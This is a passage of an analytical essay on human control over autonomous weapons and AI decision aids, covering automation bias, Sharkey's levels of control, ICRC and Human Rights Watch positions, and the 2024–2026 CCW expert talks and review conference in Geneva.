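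Although such an aid destroys nothing by itself, its recommendation comes first and so frames everything the officer thinks about afterwards. People tend to trust automated advice and look for evidence that confirms it. An officer who believes the machine has processed more information than she could will find it hard to disagree. Wood argues that if she simply defers, she isn't meaningfully controlling anything, even though she makes the final choice in every strike.

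In Michon's terms, the machine supplies the plan and the human supplies only the operation. Judged by the highest score, the human has full control, because nothing happens unless she presses the button. This is about the worst result the definition gives, because it treats her like the manual driver although she does little more than pass on a command.

The test that revealed the taxi company's influence on its passenger also works here, with the machine's recommendation in place of the suggested pharmacy. Approval rates alone aren't enough, because an officer who approves 95 of 100 recommendations may be deferring to the machine, or the machine may have been right 95 times. Trainers could plant mistakes among the recommendations and count how many she rejects. If she approves 19 of 20 planted mistakes, she is deferring to the machine, but if she rejects 19, it is only saving her time.

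Time also matters. The Washington Post reported that the US military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify almost a thousand targets on the first day of its war with Iran, according to The Insider's *США и Россия исключили из проекта правил для ИИ-оружия обязательную проверку цели*, a Russian-language summary of the story. One team checking a thousand targets in turn over 24 hours would have less than a minute and a half for each. Several teams working at once would have longer, and the summary doesn't describe how anyone checked the targets, so the figure shows only why speed is a concern.

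Wood calls the two cases different in kind. He considers the objection that somebody also sets the parameters of a decision aid, and answers that the user of an autonomous weapon has to think through the whole engagement herself before launch. That is true of the careful user he describes, but a careless one might launch the weapon into a map square that a decision aid picked for her. A careful officer might use the aid to find errors in a plan she has already made, and Wood allows that not every decision aid takes over its user's will. The distinction therefore seems to depend more on how people use a machine than on its type.

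It also raises a question about Ekelhof's pilot, who defers to his briefing as thoroughly as any officer defers to software. But people prepared the briefing and, unlike software, they can explain it and take the blame for it.

### Control that varies with the context

Wood's case is most convincing for tanks. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) helps to explain why. Tanks, military radars and warships are military objectives by nature, so they are unlikely to have become civilian objects by the time a weapon strikes. Other objects are targets only because of how people use them. A civilian bus may carry soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon, but it will fit the same target profile both times.

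People can change status even faster, since a soldier can become a protected person within seconds by surrendering or being too badly wounded to fight. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violating the law. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger, and to restrict all others to targets that are military objectives by nature. Wood's limits of time and place don't solve this problem very well, because a time limit short enough to rule out a surrender would leave the weapon almost no time to search.

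Human Rights Watch also wants a general rule on control. Its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) calls for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack such control, and treats the exact term for it as less important. The group also wants a weapon's effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for using it. Wood could accept most of this last demand, since he requires a competent user to foresee what the weapon will do.

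In a 2021 article, the political theorist Elke Schwarz raised the more basic question of whether people can meaningfully control weapons that rely on AI at all. She argues that the speed and logic of these systems leave less and less room for moral judgement. Her argument applies to an officer who has a minute for each target. It is less persuasive for an officer who spends a morning deciding whether to send an anti-tank weapon to a particular valley, unless the officer's maps and intelligence also come from AI that he or she can't question.

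In a 2021 chapter, Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini propose a "differentiated and prudential" approach, which falls between a ban and Wood's view. It is differentiated because the control people need to have over a weapon depends on the weapon and its use, and prudential because strict control is the default and any relaxation requires agreement between states. Missile defence is an obvious candidate for an exception. Noel Sharkey's five levels of human control, which Umbrello reproduces, illustrate the choices. The last column applies the counterfactual reading of the 2019 definition.

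| Level | Who does what | Human influence on the choice of target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human selects the target and starts the attack | Full |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a human chooses | Limited to the suggestions |
| 3 | A program selects the target and a human must approve it | Can only refuse |
| 4 | A program selects the target and a human has limited time to veto it | Can refuse if she is quick enough |
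| 5 | A program selects the target and attacks | Only through the plan |

The approach avoids the problem that missile defence poses for a uniform rule. It also places the burden of proof on whoever wants less control, which seems right when a mistake can kill someone. But Sharkey's levels measure only who chooses and who can refuse. An officer who approves everything at level 3 may have less control than Wood's careful user at level 5. So even if states agreed on a level for each kind of weapon, they would still need rules about training, time and information.

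### The Geneva talks

Diplomats have discussed these questions for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 states parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on the elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons.

The experts' drafts did not use the phrase "meaningful human control", which Wood suspects some states found too political. By November 2024 the draft referred to "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and would have banned weapons that operate without it, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Later versions changed the order to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

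The adjective suits Amoroso and Tamburrini's approach, but it doesn't specify what each context requires. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, asked delegations in 2025 whether the wording allowed people to exercise control indirectly, for instance before a system selects its target. Wood and Human Rights Watch disagree on this question. If the answer is yes, a commander's plan may be enough for control.

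The experts adopted their final report by consensus at the end of their last session. The adoption came after midnight, but the chair dated it Friday 4 September 2026. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the text's description of human control and judgement as necessary for complying with international law, but complained that the United States, Russia and others had weakened the rest. The final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability or ethical considerations. According to The Insider, The Washington Post reported that the two countries also secured the removal of a requirement that a human check AI-selected targets before a strike.

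Delegations then gave the surviving words different meanings. By the last day they were discussing "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said this phrase should not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also said the text permits autonomous functions within limits a human has authorised in advance. This is close to Wood's position. Russia told a later meeting that human control is important but that each state should decide what form it takes, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria wanted humans always to remain in control, and regretted that a few delegations had made far-reaching changes at the last minute.

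The chair was more precise about which weapons the text covers. According to the same United Nations transcript of the last day, he said this depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended it for. He also distinguished a specific group of targets that the attackers have picked out, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the system chooses. A weapon that chooses targets within a class counts as autonomous. On this reading, "every armoured vehicle in this square" describes a class, while "the column we saw crossing the bridge" describes a specific group. The distinction reflects how much the commander had decided, which her strategic score under the 2019 definition does not measure.

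The treaty's members considered the report at a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. About 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to a Reuters story relayed in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

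The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed negotiations the month before. However, that majority can't impose a definition of control on the treaty's members, because a single objection prevents consensus.
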